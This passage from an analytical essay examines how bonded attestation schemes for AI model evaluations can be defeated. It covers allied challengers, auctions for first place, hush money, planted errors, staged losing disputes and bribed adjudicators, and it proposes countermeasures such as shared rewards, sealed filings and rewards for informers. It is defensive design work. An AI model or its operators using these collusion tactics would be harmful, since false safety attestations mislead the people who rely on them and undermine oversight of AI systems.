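The same trick works against a bond. Suppose the evaluator in the running example knowingly signed a false attestation, and an honest challenger files a dispute on day 30. The evaluator asks a friend to file too, concedes quickly to the friend and drags out the honest dispute. The friend collects the $500,000 reward and returns it to the evaluator. The evaluator has then lost $500,000 instead of $1 million, and the honest challenger has spent up to $40,000 and gets no reward.

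Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, analyzes this deal on optimistic rollups. A cheat whose ally wins loses only

(1 − α) × B

so a larger share for challengers makes lying cheaper. At a share of 80%, the evaluator would lose just $200,000. The detection rate needed to deter a lie worth $300,000 is 23% without an ally. With one, it rises to 38% at a 50% share and 60% at an 80% share.

In Lee's second version, the cheat needs no ally. It auctions a guarantee of finishing first to challengers who have already filed. They all want the same reward, so they bid nearly all of it. If nine bidders value a $500,000 reward at amounts spread evenly between $480,000 and $500,000, the cheat loses about $504,000 on average, almost as little as with an ally. Lee probably overstates how many would join, because his condition for bidding includes the winner's gain but not the chance of losing the auction and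 still paying to take part.

Unequal treatment could expose a challenger who is secretly the evaluator's ally. If an evaluator answers one challenger within a day and keeps another waiting three weeks, the adjudicator should ask why. But the evaluator knows what is false about its attestation, so it can also prepare the ally's evidence before signing, which lets the ally move quickly for reasons that look innocent.

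Some working systems limit what an ally can recover. UMA, the service that settles disputes for Polymarket, gives a successful disputer only half of the loser's bond. UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains that otherwise a cheat about to be caught could dispute its own claim first. If each side posts $10,000, the winner gets $15,000 and UMA keeps $5,000. In the attention tests that Mamageishvili and Felten propose, whoever exposes a careless checker also gets half of the penalty, and nobody gets the rest.

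An incident in August 2026 showed how much this rule can cost people who dispute their own answers. Someone copied 7,605 Polymarket questions onto UMA, and at least 88 of the copies had a challenge period of almost 32 years. One operator's program answered those 88, which locked up its bonds. According to *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests*, the operator could free the money only by disputing its own answers. It disputed 86 of them and lost $37,875 of the $54,250 it had posted on those answers, or 70%, because UMA takes a fixed fee before splitting the rest. The operator said all its answers were correct and asked for a refund, so the rule can also penalize honest people. Another account saw the last two disputes coming and filed them first, as a cheat's ally would.

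Arbitrum's 1% reward for defenders leaves an ally even less to recover. With a larger reward, an attacker could profit by posting the honest side's bonds as well, according to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*. OpenZeppelin's *AIP BOLD Security Analysis* suggested a larger reward paid after a delay of perhaps six months, so that Arbitrum's members could cancel it if they noticed that the same party was on both sides of a dispute. A 1% reward would be too small for AI evaluations, where it would come to $10,000 and checking would cost $40,000.

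### Why one prize for the first challenger fails

*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) examines whether any rules can ensure both that an honest challenger who disputes a false claim does not lose money on average, and that the cheat and its allies together lose at least a set fraction of the bond. When only one challenger can win the reward, whether this is possible depends on who controls the order of challenges.

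If the accused can sell the first place among challengers, its ally can outbid everyone, because the payment goes to its own side. Honest challengers then never win, and each loses whatever it spent on finding the error. No bond or reward is large enough to change this. On a rollup, a cheat might gain similar control by bribing the parties that choose which transactions go into blocks. Berger and colleagues estimated the cost of that attack. In an AI evaluation, a developer could put an ally first by giving it the model and logs on the first day while others wait for access.

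If a neutral outsider sells first place, honest challengers bid against one another until the winner has almost nothing left. No challenger, including the winner, can then recover the cost of finding the error. An AI scheme can avoid this by not selling places.

A fair draw among everyone who files at about the same time works only for small groups. Each of N challengers has a 1 in N chance of winning, but all of them pay to find the error, so they break even only if

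α × B ≥ N × (cost of finding the error) + (cost of the dispute)

If finding the error costs $25,000 and the dispute $15,000, as before, the reward for 12 challengers must be at least $315,000. For 20, it must be at least $515,000, which is more than the scheme offers. Raising the reward also returns more money to any colluders in the draw. If a third of the challengers are colluding and the colluders must lose at least 80% of the bond on average, the challenger's share can't exceed 60%. At that share, the draw can support at most 23 challengers.

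### Paying every valid challenger

The alternative is to divide the reward equally among all valid challengers and destroy the rest of the bond, which blockchain designers call burning. The order of challenges then hardly matters, and an ally can recover only its own portion. If η is the fraction of the bond that the colluders must lose, and φ is the fraction of challengers who are colluding, both requirements hold when

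N × c / B ≤ α ≤ (1 − η) / φ

provided α is no more than 100%. The left side covers every challenger's costs, and the right side limits how much the colluders get back.

Suppose 12 people challenge the $1 million bond, 4 of them are colluding with the evaluator, and the evaluator must lose at least 80% of the bond. Covering 12 challengers at $40,000 each takes $480,000, so the challengers' share of the bond must be at least 48%. The share can be at most 60%, because the colluders receive a third of it and the evaluator can get back no more than 20% of the bond through them.

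| Challenger's share | Each honest challenger's profit | Colluders' loss with 12 equal winners | Colluders' loss if an ally takes a single prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | $0 | $840,000 | $520,000 |
| 50% | $1,700 | $833,000 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $10,000 | $800,000 | $400,000 |
| 100% | $43,300 | $667,000 | $0 |

With four colluders, an $800,000 bond is enough for up to 20 challengers. Beyond that, each additional one adds $40,000 to the bond required.

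A scheme for AI evaluations that holds bonds in a bank can't destroy part of a bond as a blockchain program can, but it could pay that part into a public treasury. The money should not go to any fund that might later give a grant to the evaluator or its friends.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers collude, but an evaluator can recruit more friends or have one friend file under several names. At a 50% share, a thirteenth challenger cuts each payment to about $38,500, so every honest challenger loses money. The scheme would have to check challengers' identities, and honest challengers would still have to guess how many others will file.

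They also assume that a dispute always exposes the false claim. Suppose instead that the adjudicator rejects a fifth of valid challenges, and all 12 challengers win or lose together. The reward would then have to be at least 63% of the bond to cover their costs and lost deposits. That is above the 60% limit, so no share would meet both requirements.

The hardest assumption to meet is that an honest challenger takes part. Challengers have to pay for checking before they know whether the attestation is false, and the formula protects them from loss only if it is. At a 50% share, 12 challengers who each earn $41,700 from a false attestation would break even only if 96% of attestations were false. If AI agents cut the whole cost to $4,000, they would break even at about 10%. Dividing the reward therefore makes the verifier's dilemma worse, and the scheme would need another way to pay for routine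 checking.

### Hush money

Burning part of the bond also makes it easier to buy a challenger's silence. Suppose only one challenger has proof that the attestation is false. Filing it would earn the challenger $500,000 and cost the evaluator $1 million, so both do better if the evaluator secretly pays the challenger $600,000 not to file. Together they keep the $500,000 that the scheme would have burned. If the challenger's share were 100%, the bond alone would leave them nothing extra to split, but an ally of the evaluator could then recover all of it, so no single share prevents both deals.

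The deal harms people who rely on the attestation, because a false attestation becomes final. A developer may also stand to lose far more than the bond. If launching on time would earn it $50 million, a $600,000 payment is a minor expense.

Each additional independent challenger raises the total cost of buying silence. Even if all the others agree to stay silent, the last one can still claim the whole $500,000, so each must be paid more than that. An evaluator protecting a $1 million bond and a $300,000 gain could afford to silence two challengers but not three. The developer could afford to silence nearly a hundred if it knew who they were, but it would learn of most only when they filed or got in touch. A rival or a journalist might also refuse any payment.

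American drug patents show how such deals work when the first challenger gets a special prize. The first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patent can win 180 days of exclusive rights to sell a generic version. Solvay, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, sued two companies that planned generic versions, Actavis and Paddock. It then agreed to pay both, along with a third manufacturer, Par, which had sided with Paddock. Paddock was to get $12 million, Par $60 million, and Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Applies Antitrust Scrutiny to ANDA Reverse Payment Settlement Agreements*. Actavis agreed not to sell its generic until August 2015, and the others made similar promises. The companies described the money as payment for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors.

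In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals can violate antitrust law. According to *Supreme Court*, a summary of the ruling by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, the justices noted that later challengers stand to win much less than the first. Paying off the first challenger therefore removes the one with the most reason to continue. An AI scheme could prevent this by passing the whole reward to the next valid challenger whenever someone withdraws.

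Scrutiny appears to have made these payments less common. Drug companies must report patent settlements to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). FTC staff flagged 28 possible cases of paying for delay in fiscal 2011, 18 of them with first challengers, according to the National Law Review. The Center for Biosimilars reports that the number peaked at 40 in 2012 and had fallen to 14 by 2015, and that the FTC's chairman credited the ruling for the decline. But some settlements still include payments. In fiscal 2020, the FTC found 11 settlements with first challengers, out of 94, that both paid the generic company and restricted its sales, and ten of those described the payment as litigation fees.

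A developer could similarly hire a challenger as a consultant. A bonded scheme should therefore require evaluators and developers to disclose all payments to people who have tested the model, including fees for unrelated work.

### Planting an error to split someone else's bond

An evaluator loses little by signing a false attestation if somebody else posted most of the money behind it. Suppose a developer has posted $50 million and the evaluator $300,000. The evaluator deliberately misgrades enough answers to make the attestation false, then tells a friend where to find the errors. If the challenger receives the usual 50% share, the friend collects $25 million from the developer's bond alone and splits it with the evaluator.

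Insurance creates the same temptation on a smaller scale. If an insurer covers all but $100,000 of a $1 million bond, the evaluator can lose that $100,000 to a friend's challenge and share the friend's $500,000 reward. An evaluator that plants errors to test challengers could also sell the locations of those errors.

The friend's test logs might expose the deal, so the rules should require challengers to submit theirs in full. A challenger who goes straight to the altered answers without testing anything else probably had inside information. But a friend who knows this can run some pointless tests first. It would be safer to let the developer or insurer inspect the evaluator's work before posting money, and to base the challenger's reward only on what the evaluator loses. The evaluator and the friend then couldn't profit together, because the friend would only be winning the evaluator's own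 money, though challengers would earn much less for exposing errors on which others had staked large sums.

### Losing on purpose

A friendly challenger can also file a weak dispute and lose it, so that the attestation appears to have survived a serious test. The evaluator gains credibility, and readers who trust the attestation too much are harmed. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021), a design for staking money on mathematical proofs, describes people who challenge the doubtful steps in their own proof and then answer those challenges to intimidate skeptics.

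In the running example, a staged loss costs a $10,000 deposit. If the scheme pays lost deposits to the evaluator to cover its defense, the money goes back to the evaluator's side and the deal is almost free, even with a $60,000 deposit. Burning half of every lost deposit would raise the cost of a staged loss to $30,000 with that larger deposit, but an honest evaluator would recover only half of its costs after a baseless challenge.

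Requiring 19 failures in 1,000 prompts before a confirmatory run makes it easier to recognize staged challenges, which are meant to fail. A colluding challenger who invents failures will be caught when the adjudicator reruns those prompts, and one who submits real failures might win. The scheme should publish the evidence behind every failed challenge, and readers should not trust an attestation more because it was challenged if the dispute never reached a confirmatory run.

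Challengers have offered to lose in exchange for money. In 2021 the company OpenSky asked the US patent office to cancel a patent that had helped another company, VLSI, win a large verdict. Intel later joined the challenge. In 2022 OpenSky's lawyers offered VLSI a secret agreement in writing without telling Intel, according to IPWatchdog's *Vidal Bans OpenSky from Active Role in VLSI IPR* (2022). VLSI revealed the offer. OpenSky had also sought payments from Intel, according to RPX's *Vidal Reinstates Sanctioned PTAB Petitioners in VLSI IPRs*.

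USPTO's *Director Vidal issues a precedential Director review decision* states that OpenSky abused the process by trying to extract payment from both companies. The office barred OpenSky from an active role in the case, though the director later lifted that ban. The offer came to light because VLSI stood to gain by discrediting its challenger. An evaluator that had issued a false attestation would have accepted the offer and kept quiet.

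### Bribing the adjudicator

An evaluator who could lose $1 million might bribe the people deciding the dispute. If each member of a three-person panel earns $20,000, the evaluator could bribe two of them with $200,000 each, ten times their fee, and still save $600,000. The honest challenger would lose $50,000. A challenger could also bribe a panel to rule against a true attestation, but would have less to spend because the reward is $500,000.

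Votes by a crowd can be even cheaper to buy. A blog post from the Ethereum Foundation (2015) analyzes a bribe that may cost nothing. Suppose each voter who sides with the majority earns $100. A briber promises $110 to anyone who votes for the wrong answer, but only if the right answer wins. A voter who expects the right answer to win can then earn $110 instead of $100 by voting for the wrong one. A voter who expects the wrong answer to win also votes for it, to earn the usual $100. If everyone follows this reasoning, the wrong answer wins and the briber owes nothing. Voters could instead coordinate so that 51% vote for the right answer and 49% collect the bribe, but a large enough bribe would tempt some of the 51% to switch.

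In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, jurors post their own bonds and forfeit them for absence, abstention or poor ratings. Forfeited bonds go to a reserve fund, so neither side profits from them. The bonds encourage diligence, but a bribe larger than the bond would still work. A scheme for AI evaluations could make bribery harder by choosing panelists at random shortly before the hearing, making them publish their reasons, and letting either side appeal to a different panel. If the second panel reached the opposite conclusion from the same test results, that would justify an investigation, though it would not prove bribery.

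### Sealed filings and rewards for informers

Lee suggests two ways to stop an ally from overtaking an honest challenger. One is to hold the reward until every dispute over the claim has ended, then divide it by a fixed rule. The other is sealed filing, in which challengers first submit only a fingerprint of their decision and reveal the decision later, so an ally can't copy a challenge or react to it. Submitting a fingerprint could reveal that a challenge is coming, but periodic tests that require all checkers to submit one would hide the real challenges.

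If challengers control when to open their sealed evidence, a dishonest evaluator's friend could file in advance and reveal the evidence only if an honest challenger appeared. An AI scheme should therefore give the sealed evidence to a neutral custodian who opens every filing at the deadline. A dishonest evaluator who had a friend file would then be certain to expose its own false attestation. Evidence of a serious danger might stay hidden for weeks, however, so the custodian would need the power to open urgent filings early.

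Bans on private settlement, like the consent rule in the False Claims Act, stop a challenger from taking money to drop a dispute after filing it. They don't cover someone who is paid not to file, because there is no dispute to withdraw. The statute of Henry VII went further by letting an honest person recover the penalty despite an earlier collusive suit, canceling private releases and sending colluding defendants to prison for two years. An AI scheme could similarly reopen any attestation that became final through a secret deal and refuse to enforce promises of silence.

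Larger rewards for insiders would make the people in a deal distrust one another. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) applies this idea to a customer who gives two cloud companies the same computation and compares their answers. The companies could agree to return the same wrong answer, so the customer offers a "traitor's contract" to whichever secretly reports the agreement and supplies its own answer. The customer sets aside the normal fee plus twice the company's deposit, less the cost of checking the report. The informer must deposit that checking cost in advance, which discourages false reports.

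In the running example, a challenger who has accepted $600,000 for silence could report the deal, keep the bribe and still collect the $500,000 reward. An evaluator that expects this won't pay in advance. But it can pay in installments, much as Solvay agreed to pay Actavis over nine years, starting after the challenge period ends and stopping if the challenger reports the deal. The reward for informers would then have to exceed the payments still to come and remain available for years after the bond is returned. The money would have to come from a fund or a penalty on the briber.
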